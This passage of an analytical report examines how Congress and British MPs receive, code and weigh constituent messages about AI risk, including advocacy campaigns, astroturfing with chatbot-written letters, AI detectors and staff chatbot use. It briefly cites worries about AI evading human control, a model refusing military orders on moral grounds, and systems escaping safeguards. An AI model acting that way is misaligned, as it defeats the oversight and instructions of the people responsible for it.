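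Some of what happened in Parliament had causes other than ControlAI's campaign. In the Lords debate of January 8 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat and to seek an international prohibition. ControlAI wanted the same things, but the peer had first spoken about the subject while in their 20s and traced the interest to a book. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the question for a debate on controlling AI cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. That warning would have interested some peers even if ControlAI had briefed no one.

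García Martínez names two other outside causes, the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. ControlAI could separate its effect from these by randomly dividing the legislators it hasn't yet approached into two groups and briefing one six months before the other. If the group briefed first asked more questions about superintelligence during those months, the briefings would be the likely reason.

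ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the companies it wants to restrain. From late 2024 through 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, but the gap may help explain why the campaign has done much better with backbenchers than with the government.

### How many people sent 160,000 messages

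ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British legislators. That is about 5.3 messages per person, so counting each message as a different constituent would overstate the number of senders.

The overcount within a single office is probably smaller. Most Americans have one representative and two senators, so a person who writes to all three sends three messages at once. If every sender did this, an average of 5.3 messages per sender would mean about 1.8 messages to each office. A House office that logged 90 messages would then have heard from about 50 people. A few very active senders can also skew the average, so counting distinct names and addresses would be more reliable than dividing by 1.8.

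Most of the messages probably went to Congress. lgonza and the co-author report that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026. Even if all 30,000 senders had been American, they would average 69 per House district. About a third of adults told ABC News in October that they saw a high risk of human extinction, equivalent to roughly 200,000 people in an average district. At most about one in 3,000 of them had written through ControlAI's tools, so the messages are a poor measure of how many residents share the worry.

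ControlAI later put the total at 195,000 messages, all asking legislators to support a ban on superintelligence. The group doesn't give a new number of senders, but if the average number of messages per person hasn't changed, about 37,000 people sent them.

The emails seem to have won few supporters directly. lgonza and the co-author credit the British emails with only five to ten signatures on the campaign statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks they mattered more, because MPs who had heard from constituents took the subject more seriously and found it easier to get involved. Both could be right, since an email that helps secure a meeting would not be credited with the signature that follows. But emails probably work less well than briefings, since an email takes a resident a minute or two and a briefing takes 45 minutes of a legislator's day.

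### What congressional staff told advocates

American advocates have described very different reactions from Congress, depending on the year and what they asked for. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, covers 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus had cold-emailed technology staffers and expected them to laugh at extinction as science fiction. Many instead said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some already worried about a system like the one in the "Terminator" films.

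Orpheus points out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, so their friendliness proved little. Some staffers gave better signs of interest by sharing draft work or making introductions, including two to members of Congress. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing or helping to lead legislation. Many asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill, which he didn't. He counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help a bill along. Others were concerned but glad to leave the work to someone else.

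By 2025, advocates who raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff were getting "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". One of them guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, but that a smaller movement might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China credibly agreed to join.

This doesn't necessarily mean that staff had become less open since 2023. Orpheus asked about licensing advanced AI and rarely emphasized loss of control, which he later regretted. The staffers who met him didn't have to decide whether to stop a whole line of research. A staffer may be interested in a warning about extinction but lose interest when a visitor proposes a moratorium that Congress has no obvious way to pass.

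#### Whether that changed in 2026

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand this outright. He and Representative Greg Casar published the bill on September 23. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

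The change was mostly among Democrats. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressive Democrats wanted Congress and presidential candidates to make the ban a priority. The same day, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans dismissing the warnings as a money grab by AI companies. Orpheus worried in 2023 that the subject might become polarized. Among legislators it now partly has, although a quarter of Republican adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction.

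Some Republicans had raised other worries about AI earlier in the year. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a page from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable on April 16 where William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether it should be illegal for AI to turn someone's likeness into pornography. John McGuire of Virginia feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces take lethal action. A campaigner who spoke to either congressman only about extinction could easily miss the AI problem he was already thinking about.

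Advocacy groups probably weren't the main cause of September's alarm. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) links it to warnings from Anthropic insiders that week. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI had contacted congressional offices two days earlier to urge them to act. The summer's hacking incidents had also given legislators something concrete to worry about.

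Still, advocates may have made legislators more receptive. By May, ControlAI's American staff, equivalent to little more than one full-time person, had met with 18 members of Congress and with staff in more than 90 offices. PauseAI volunteers also lobbied Congress. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that their meetings were hard to evaluate but seemed positive, and that staff asked useful questions. Those questions are somewhat encouraging, but staff are polite to almost everyone, as Orpheus had observed three years earlier.

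### One phone call with up to three requests

Many people who contact Congress about extinction risk do it through general campaign services that also cover dozens of other subjects. One of these is 5 Calls, a nonprofit that gives people scripts for phoning their representatives. The September 2026 script in 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* asks callers to choose one to three of these six requests:

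- support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is the Sanders and Casar bill;
- support the AI Kill Switch Act, so that companies can rein in their own systems in an emergency;
- demand oversight of data centers' use of land, water and energy;
- push for a bipartisan congressional committee on AI;
- demand transparency about the Trump administration's dealings with China on AI;
- hold hearings on AI companies' admissions that their systems escaped safeguards.

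The script lets callers make one, two or three of six requests, which allows 41 different combinations. If staff record every call as "AI regulation: in favor", they lose which requests the caller chose, the only part of the call that callers decide for themselves.

If the caller gives a real local address, an office can reasonably infer that a constituent cared enough to call, which takes more effort than signing a petition. It can also infer that the constituent wants Congress to do more about AI and is willing to name at least one specific step. The office can't tell from the call why the caller chose that step, or whether they would have phoned without a script.

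The requests that callers leave out are even harder to interpret. Someone who asks for the ban, the kill switch and the hearings has reached the limit of three requests and may still be angry about data centers. The order of the list could also affect what callers ask for. If 60 callers made an average of two requests each and chose at random, each of the six requests would come up about 20 times. If 45 callers mentioned the superintelligence ban, they might prefer it, or they might have started at the top of the list and stopped early.

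The script also describes the superintelligence bill only as a way to pause advanced development until federal safety rules are in place. The bill's name contains "ban", but a caller who hasn't read further might not realize the ban would be permanent. Since Quinnipiac found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it, an office shouldn't assume every caller wants the whole bill.

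Callers are probably not politically representative of the district either. Other scripts on the same site call for impeaching the defense secretary and abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE, so most users are likely on the left. Many Republican voters worry about AI too, though.

#### When the choice disappears

People can also copy the script into a letter that doesn't let senders choose among the requests. On September 30, a user of Resistbot, a service that delivers letters to Congress by text message, posted all six requests almost word for word. The letter, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, shows 686 signers. An office could record 686 supporters for each request, even if half of the signers cared only about water.

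A letter with one request is easier to interpret than a letter with several. The 271 signers of Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* asked only for that bill, and their letter gives the dangers of powerful AI as the reason. The 86 signers of Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI* asked for both the superintelligence ban and a moratorium on data centers, in a letter that is mostly about electric bills, water, tax breaks and entry-level jobs. Some of these signers may never have thought about extinction, but an office that sorts its mail by bill number would count them with people whose main concern is extinction.

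The organization behind a message can be just as misleading. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that hosted the November press conference on data centers, also campaigns for the superintelligence ban. In *Congress*, its petition for the bill, the group argues that AI could wipe out humanity. ControlAI, whose main concern is that risk, says it does not support moratoriums on data centers because they don't address it. A resident who asks for both a superintelligence ban and a data center moratorium could have heard from either group, both or neither, so staff who want to know what worries the caller should ask which request matters most and why.

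## How an office logs messages and spots manufactured ones

When someone writes to Congress about AI, junior staff reduce the message to a few database entries and pass on little of its original wording. Those entries largely determine whether the legislator finds out that people are writing about AI. Staff also have to judge whether a real resident sent the message, which is harder now that one person with a chatbot can produce thousands of differently worded letters.

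### How much mail Congress gets

Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to Noveck's *Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee in December 2025. The number includes requests for tours and help as well as opinions, and Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, gives no source for it. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a guide for advocates, puts the total for 2004 at more than 200 million. The two figures probably count different things, since it seems unlikely that the volume has fallen by more than half.

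The guide estimates that the average House office, which can employ at most 18 people full-time, received about 65,000 emails in 2020, or 1,250 a week. Staff estimate that at least 66% of incoming messages are form messages, and the share could be as high as 90%. If those shares hold for email, 825 to 1,125 of the week's emails come from templates, and people write the other 125 to 425 themselves. A campaign that produced 450 emails about AI in one week would outnumber all the emails residents wrote in their own words.

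### From the inbox to the mail report

Imagine that a bookkeeper emails her representative to say she expects AI to replace her and wants Congress to do something. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy, a political scientist, quotes a representative who said of handling mail that "there are 435 different ways it's done". But the bookkeeper's email will usually go through these six steps:

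1. Receipt: an intern or staff assistant separates opinions from casework, meeting requests and tour requests.
2. Address check: the same person confirms that the sender lives in the district.
3. Issue code: an intern, a staff assistant or a legislative correspondent, whose main job is drafting replies, tags the message with a subject such as "labor".
4. Tally: the office's software counts the messages under each tag, and staff may also note whether the sender is for or against something.
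5. Reply: the legislative correspondent looks for an existing letter on the subject. If there isn't one, the correspondent drafts it, and the legislative director or chief of staff usually has to approve it.
6. Mail report: staff prepare it for senior colleagues, most often once a week.

Offices lose information at several of these steps. Abernathy surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014 and found that 95% recorded every letter and email, but only 79% recorded phone calls and 9% recorded Facebook messages. Most offices (89%) tagged the issue, while 65% noted the sender's position. About a third of offices, then, would count the bookkeeper's email under "labor" without recording what she wanted.

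The mail report leaves out even more. About half of the offices listed only the top issues, 34% listed every issue and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they broke the messages down into support and opposition. According to the guide for advocates, just half of offices gave the report to the legislator, compared with 78% that gave it to the chief of staff. A quarter of the reports quoted constituents, sometimes because a message was unusual or important, so the words of a vivid personal letter have some chance of reaching the legislator. These figures are more than ten years old, and office practices may have changed since.

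The need to reply quickly can also affect how staff code a message. The *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics*, from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, describes sorting mail by whether a standard reply already exists or someone must write a new one. This clears most of the mail quickly, but if the office has a standard letter about jobs and none about AI, a busy staffer has a reason to code the bookkeeper's email as an ordinary message about jobs.

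A British MP's office does similar work with a smaller staff, typically four or five people, and represents roughly 75,000 voters, compared with about 760,000 residents in a House district. The same caseworker may handle both housing problems and letters about AI. By convention MPs act only for their own constituents, so their staff check addresses too. An MP can also forward a constituent's letter to a minister and expect an answer, so a letter about AI can reach a government department even if nobody in the MP's office counts it.

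### Coding ten messages about AI

An office's choice of issue codes can completely hide that constituents are writing about AI. The table shows ten invented messages, the code each would get in an office that sorts by policy area, and the harms each sender mentions.

| Invented message | Policy area | Harms mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A paralegal's firm has stopped hiring juniors | Labor | Jobs |
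| A truck driver wants a human in every self-driving truck | Labor | Jobs |
| A father's daughter can't find a first job, and he fears AI will escape human control | Labor | Jobs, catastrophic risk |
| A retiree blames a data center for her power bill | Energy | Data centers |
| A farmer fears a data center will drain his well | Energy | Data centers |
| A teacher opposes a data center because of power bills and because it could help build a system that kills everyone | Energy | Data centers, catastrophic risk |
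| An illustrator wants payment for the use of her pictures in training | Copyright | Art |
| A voice actor wants protection from clones of his voice | Copyright | Art |
| A widow who lost money to a cloned voice wants banks to delay large transfers | Consumer fraud | Scams |
| A form message asks for a ban on superintelligence | Technology | Catastrophic risk |

Staff who sort the ten messages by policy area would file three under labor, three under energy, two under copyright, one under consumer fraud and one under technology. Suppose the office also receives 14 messages about health care, eight about immigration and five about veterans' benefits that week, and its mail report lists the top three issues. AI, labor and energy won't be on the list. If staff had filed all ten messages under AI, it would have ranked second.

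A single heading still doesn't show why the sender wrote. The father fears that AI will escape human control, but the log records only "labor" under the first scheme and "AI" under the second. "Technology" fits the form message slightly better, but it could also cover a complaint about slow broadband.

If staff recorded every harm, they would find 12 mentions in the ten messages: three each for jobs, data centers and catastrophic risk, two for art and one for scams. Catastrophic risk would tie for first place, although it did not appear under either coding scheme. These proportions are invented and don't describe real mail, but such schemes can miss any worry that people tend to mention second.

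An office can keep its policy-area codes, which help staff send each message to the right specialist, and add four fields: whether the message is about AI, every harm in the order the sender named it, what the sender wants, and whether the text matches a template. It should also count distinct senders, since one person may send several messages. The main obstacle may be the software. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, staff said their databases were slow and confusing and limited what they could record.

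### How much weight staff give each kind of message

The Congressional Management Foundation (2017) has repeatedly asked congressional staff which contacts would influence an undecided legislator. The share who thought constituent visits would have at least some influence was 99% in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015. Slides published by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organizations, give ratings for other kinds of contact, apparently from the 2010 survey.

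| Contact | Staff who said "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visits from constituents | 97% |
| Individually written letters | 90% |
| Individually written emails | 88% |
| Phone calls | 86% |
| A visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Form letters by post | 54% |
| Form emails | 51% |
| Comments on social media | 42% |

Adding "some" to "a lot" overstates the results at the top of the table. RESULTS, a group that encourages its members to meet legislators, reports in *We're Doing It Right!* that the split for visits was 46% "a lot" and 51% "some". The question was also hypothetical and concerned undecided legislators, so a visit about AI may achieve little with a legislator who has already co-sponsored the rival bill. One sponsor of the foundation's 2017 report was a society for executives of associations, many of which organize constituent visits.

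Even with these doubts, the gap between personal and form messages is large. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personalized emails would be enough for their office to consider the requested action, compared with 16% for form emails. Fifty residents who each describe a scam call in their own words could therefore achieve more than several hundred who send a form email. The Congressional Management Foundation concluded in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* that identical form emails are becoming less effective.

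The survey LegBranch published, of staff in 26 offices, is much more discouraging. Staff said that most calls and emails had little value for making policy because the senders were misinformed, wrote too late or raised subjects the legislator wasn't working on. They used the messages to keep rough track of public feeling, and they sent replies. The two sets of results can be reconciled because the foundation asked what might sway an undecided legislator, while staff in the LegBranch survey described what they do with the mail they get, most of which comes from templates.

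### Templates, astroturfing and machine-written text

Staff who suspect a batch of messages is manufactured need to determine separately who wrote the words, whether the named senders agreed to send them, and who organized the effort. A nurse who asks a chatbot to write her letter is still a real constituent. If a company pays a copywriter to write letters and signs them with residents' names without asking, the messages are fake even though a person wrote them.

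Templated messages are the easiest to find because software can compare their text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules and received 21.7 million. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the comments. One college student used a script to submit seven million comments. Shared wording alone doesn't prove fraud, though, since thousands of real people may send the same form message.

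Astroturfing is organized pressure made to look like spontaneous feedback from ordinary residents. Staff can't tell from comparing texts whether the senders agreed to take part, so they have to ask. They could phone a random sample and ask whether each person sent or authorized the message. If 40 people answer and all say yes, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than about 7.5% of the messages are fake, because at 7.5% the chance of 40 genuine answers in a row would be 0.925⁴⁰, or about 4%. But invented people don't answer the phone, so staff should also record how many calls failed. They can then ask the organizer how it found the senders and who paid for the campaign.

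Comparing texts doesn't catch letters written by a chatbot, because a chatbot words each one differently. Bland language, contradictions and a lack of local detail can suggest machine writing, but many people write bland letters, and a chatbot will mention the local high school if told to. These signs have also become less reliable as the models have improved.

### The Cornell experiment

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters differently from human ones. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, generated new letters based on these examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails, some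 written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message.

The response rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI letters. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher rate, though the difference could have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their rate was about four points lower.

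The overall gap is small but probably real. If half the emails came from GPT-3, the margin of error on the difference is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 16,199 + 0.25 ÷ 16,199), or 1.1 points. Some legislators evidently noticed mistakes in the AI letters. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a puzzled reply asking whether the sender's name was really Rebecca.

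A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, because an office may send its standard answer to every message that seems to express an opinion. The experiment also tested state legislators, some of whom have no full-time staff. A congressional office that checks addresses would catch some invented constituents, however well written their letters were, unless the sender had copied real names and addresses from a list. But GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, which are unlikely to make mistakes such as calling Rebecca a father. If Kreps and Kriner repeated the experiment now, the gap would probably be smaller.

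### 20,000 comments about gas heaters

The best-documented recent case involves a regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while a typical agenda item draws fewer than half a dozen. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

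The district's staff had become suspicious and examined the comments' language patterns and metadata. They also contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and the other three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five replies is very weak evidence about the other comments. The share of fakes in the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had really sent a comment, to about 99%, if none of them had. The district never established that AI had written the comments, and CiviClick didn't answer the newspaper's questions about how it had used AI. The state senator who later wrote a bill on the subject spoke of at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI", which is more than this evidence shows.

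Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had told residents about the rules' high cost and made it easy for them to object. He didn't say who had paid for it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 comments would mean a response rate of about 4%, which is possible.

It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result. People inside the agency thought the comments almost certainly influenced the board, and the vote would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action against any such rules, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the meeting worried about costs.

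Something similar seems to have happened in the San Francisco Bay Area. *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) cites a newspaper investigation into comments sent to the region's air district. Residents whose names appeared on comments said they had never submitted them, and one said "This was forged" about the letter in their name.

### Real residents who had help

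An office that becomes too suspicious will ignore real constituents. Of 219 people who told the Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (2025) how they had contacted Congress, 19.6% had used a third-party platform such as an advocacy website. A rule against messages from such platforms would block messages from many real constituents. The California committee points out that chatbots also help people who find formal writing difficult, including some with disabilities.

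California's new law, which the governor signed on September 30, is meant to address both errors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency, but lets people use AI for their own messages if they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. Two civil liberties groups had opposed an earlier version because they thought it would discourage participation without doing much about fraud. The law doesn't cover mail to Congress, but a congressional office could adopt the same distinction.

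The law also lets agencies use software to detect AI, but they should use it carefully. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that detectors could be almost 90% accurate. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, 100 of them written by a chatbot, and its detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 90 of the chatbot's emails and 90 of the 900 that people wrote themselves. So half of the flagged emails will be entirely human-written, and some of the others will come from residents who had help from a chatbot.

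It is better to check who sent a message than how it is written. If a resident confirms that she sent it, the office should count her, even if someone else wrote it and the examples and the order of the worries may not be her own.

### AI in the mailroom

Congressional staff now use AI to sort constituent mail and draft replies, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a *Washington Post* report in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff use roughly half of them. These figures cover every kind of work, so they don't show how many offices sort mail with AI.

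House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' personal information into a chatbot. They may use one to draft a reply, but without identifying the constituent. Letters usually contain names and addresses and often describe illnesses or debts, so staff would have to remove those details before using a chatbot to sort the mail. They probably don't always do this, since most told the *Post* they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them.

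Offices may soon have better tools for handling messages. The Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026) records testimony from Ken Ward, who runs the House's digital services. He described a September 2025 event where developers demonstrated software that sorts messages automatically and identifies how constituents feel. He also proposed a secure store for each member's constituent data, which approved programs could use with that member's permission. Ward added that advocacy groups already use AI to reach Congress, so the sorting software may soon have to handle AI-written letters.

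AI could solve the coding problem in the ten invented messages because it can label every harm in a letter, a task people find tedious. Noveck recommends linking each summary to the original messages and having staff check the results. An office could test a tool by coding 100 messages by hand and comparing the labels, especially for worries that senders mention second. It would also need to be careful about removing identical submissions, one of the functions Noveck lists. If the software deletes duplicates before anyone counts the senders, 200 residents who sent the same form message will be counted as one.

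Careless use of chatbots is a more immediate danger. This summer an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment that still contained the chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded". If staff paste a chatbot's summary of the mail into a report without reading it, the legislator can't know which worries the chatbot left out. Constituents may also object. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the House hearing that 80% of people in a survey found AI chatbots unacceptable for communicating with Congress on matters of substance. An office should probably not use a chatbot to answer someone like the bookkeeper who wrote because she thinks AI will replace her.

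## Estimating what a constituency thinks from the messages it sends

Even if an office codes every message correctly and confirms every sender, it hears only from the people who write. It could correct for this with simple arithmetic if it knew how often people with each worry write, but it almost never knows this. Instinct is no more reliable, because legislators and their senior staff often misjudge their constituents' opinions by 10 percentage points or more.

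### Who contacts Congress

*Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports that 21.7% of 1,001 adults surveyed in August and September 2025 said they had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past 12 months. The true share is probably lower, because people who answer surveys are more politically active than average and tend to overstate what they do. Other estimates range from 8% to 15%. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, puts the true rate at about one in seven.

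One in seven would be about 86,000 adults a year in an average House district, making contact about everything from veterans' benefits to AI. For many of them, this took little effort. Of those who had made contact, half had sent an email, about a third had answered an online poll or survey, a quarter had signed a petition, and only one in ten had visited an office.

People with college degrees are more likely to contact Congress, and Neblo calls education one of the most consistent predictors of political engagement. This could easily distort an office's view of who fears losing work to AI. A copywriter with a degree is probably more likely to write to the office than an equally worried warehouse worker without one.

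The party difference is less certain. In the 2025 survey, 25% of Democrats, 19% of Republicans and 18% of independents said they had contacted a member. If about 330 people from each party answered, the six-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would have a margin of error of about six points. The gap was reversed in 2008, when Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member (Broockman and Skovron, 2017, *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*). An office that used the 2008 rates to correct for party differences in this year's mail would therefore make its estimate worse.

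Moses and colleagues also asked people who hadn't made contact why they hadn't. About 40% said members of Congress didn't care about people like them, 37% said contact was too difficult, and 35% said the member wouldn't change position. Neblo concludes that most people's silence reflects frustration, not satisfaction. That may be true, but the survey's list of reasons didn't include being satisfied or having nothing to say. Only 10% chose "none of these reasons apply", but some contented people may have picked the nearest reason instead.

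### The mail-share formula

If each person has one main worry, then

share of mail = (share of public × writing rate) ÷ (the sum of share of public × writing rate over all worries).

The table applies this to 100,000 worried residents. All the numbers are invented.

| Main worry | Residents | Letters per 1,000 residents | Letters | Share of public | Share of mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40,000 | 1 | 40 | 40% | 8% |
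| Scams | 25,000 | 2 | 50 | 25% | 10% |
| Data centers | 15,000 | 14 | 210 | 15% | 42% |
| Catastrophic risk | 12,000 | 10 | 120 | 12% | 24% |
| Art | 8,000 | 10 | 80 | 8% | 16% |

For jobs, the formula gives (0.40 × 1) ÷ (0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 14 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.08 × 10), which is 0.4 ÷ 5.0, or 8%. Although jobs are the most common worry in the district, they account for the smallest share of the mail. Art, the least common worry there, brings in twice as many letters as jobs.

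Only the ratios between the writing rates matter. If everyone wrote twice as often, the office would receive 1,000 letters instead of 500, but the share about each worry would stay the same. People exaggerate how often they contact Congress, but this does little harm as long as people with different worries exaggerate by the same factor.

Broockman and Skovron provide a real example that compares parties instead of worries. In 2008, about 50% of residents in districts with a Republican representative were Republicans, but Republicans made up 62% of the residents who had contacted that representative. Among the Republicans, 42.9% said they had made contact. The formula gives 62% only if about 26% of everyone else made contact. In those districts, 30.4% of Democrats said they had, so independents were presumably less likely to make contact. These figures count people instead of messages, because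 the survey didn't ask how many times each person made contact.

### Working backward from the mail

An office with a poll and a mail count from the same months can estimate the writing rate for each worry by dividing its share of the mail by its share of the public. In the invented district, that gives 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2, for jobs and 42 ÷ 15, or 2.8, for data centers. A resident worried about data centers is therefore 14 times as likely to write as one worried about jobs.

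The office can use these rates when it has new mail but no new poll. It can estimate how many residents share each worry by dividing the number of letters about it by the writing rate for that worry. The rates don't improve the office's original estimate of public opinion, which came from the poll.

The estimate depends heavily on writing rates that nobody can measure precisely. Suppose the office receives the same 500 letters and knows every rate except the one for jobs.

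| Assumed writing rate for jobs | Residents implied by 40 letters | Jobs' share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 80,000 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 25% |

At the highest rate, scams would replace jobs as the district's most common worry. The difference between one letter per 2,000 people and one per 500 is far too small for an ordinary survey to detect. Even if everyone in a sample of 1,000 worried about AI and jobs, the expected number who had written about it would be 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

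The number of letters also varies by chance. An office that expects 40 letters in a year could easily receive between 28 and 52, because the margin of error on a small count is about 1.96 times its square root. Even with the correct writing rate, the estimate for jobs could fall between 32% and 46%. A misfiled letter changes the estimate more when residents rarely write about the topic, because each letter stands for more people. Each letter about jobs stands for 1,000 residents, compared with about 71 for each letter about data centers.

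Writing rates also change over time. Suppose a union sends its members a template and letters about jobs double from 40 to 80. An office using last year's rate would conclude that 57% of worried residents now worry most about jobs, when the true share could still be 40%. The office should leave form messages out of this calculation, or at least repeat it without them to see whether the answer changes much.

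### People with several worries

The formula assumes that each person has one worry, but most people have several. In the ABC News poll, for example, 65% saw a high risk of mass job loss and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. These figures don't show how many people saw both, which could be anywhere from none to 33% of respondents.

An office can treat each combination of worries as a separate group. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 adults, 50,000 worry only about jobs, 18,000 only about extinction, 15,000 about both and 17,000 about neither. The totals for each worry match the ABC poll, but the overlap is invented. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of those who worry only about jobs writes to the office, and that a campaign persuades one in 100 of all those who fear extinction to send a letter that mentions only extinction.

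The office receives 50 letters about jobs and 330 about extinction, so jobs account for 13% of the mail. But 150 of the people who wrote about extinction also worry about jobs, which means 200 of the 380 senders do, or 53%. Counting letters by topic therefore greatly understates worry about jobs, even among the people who wrote.

With five worries there are 32 possible combinations, including none. A poll of 1,000 people would average only about 31 people per combination, which is too few to estimate how often each group writes to legislators. Asking people to name their main worry and one other is more practical. The office could include the same question in its replies to constituents, which would at least show what else the senders care about.

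### How well legislators and staff know their districts

Most legislative offices never calculate what their constituents think from the messages they receive. They form an impression from mail, meetings and the news. Researchers have tested how accurate such impressions are, but the studies here cover subjects other than AI, so they can't show whether legislators overestimate or underestimate public fear of AI.

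Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the district would agree with statements on subjects such as same-sex marriage and gun control. They compared the answers with opinion in an academic survey that had 56,200 participants in 2014.

Politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were. Their largest error was on background checks for all gun sales, which about 84% of people in the average district supported, while the politicians' average guess was 48%. On same-sex marriage, their average guess was 50% when true support was 57%. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats also underestimated support for background checks by 32 points.

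Politicians in districts with more support for a policy generally gave higher estimates of that support than politicians elsewhere. Politicians were better at judging how their district compared with others than at judging how many residents agreed. A legislator might be right that her district fears data centers more than the neighboring one does but still be far off about how many residents oppose them.

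#### Staff in Congress

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes put similar questions to chiefs of staff and legislative directors (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). The 101 respondents, from 91 offices, estimated local support for five policies: background checks, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage.

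More than 80% of the congressional staff surveyed said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. But 91% underestimated constituents' support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Neither long experience in Congress nor working for a member in a close race made staff more accurate.

Staff who supported a policy gave higher estimates of public support for it, relative to the actual level, than staff who opposed it. The gap ranged from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 on guns. If the same is true of AI, aides who fear human extinction will probably overestimate how many constituents share that fear, and aides who consider it science fiction will probably underestimate the number.

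#### Whether interest groups explain the errors

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staff who relied more on business and conservative groups judged constituents' opinions less accurately than staff who relied more on unions and other mass-membership groups, most of them liberal. This doesn't prove that the business groups misled anyone. The public was more liberal than staff thought on most of the five issues, so an aide who listened mainly to liberal groups would have seemed well informed even if those groups exaggerated.

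Two experiments in the same survey tested the influence of groups more directly. In the first, staff imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of staff considered them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The share was 34% when the letters came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

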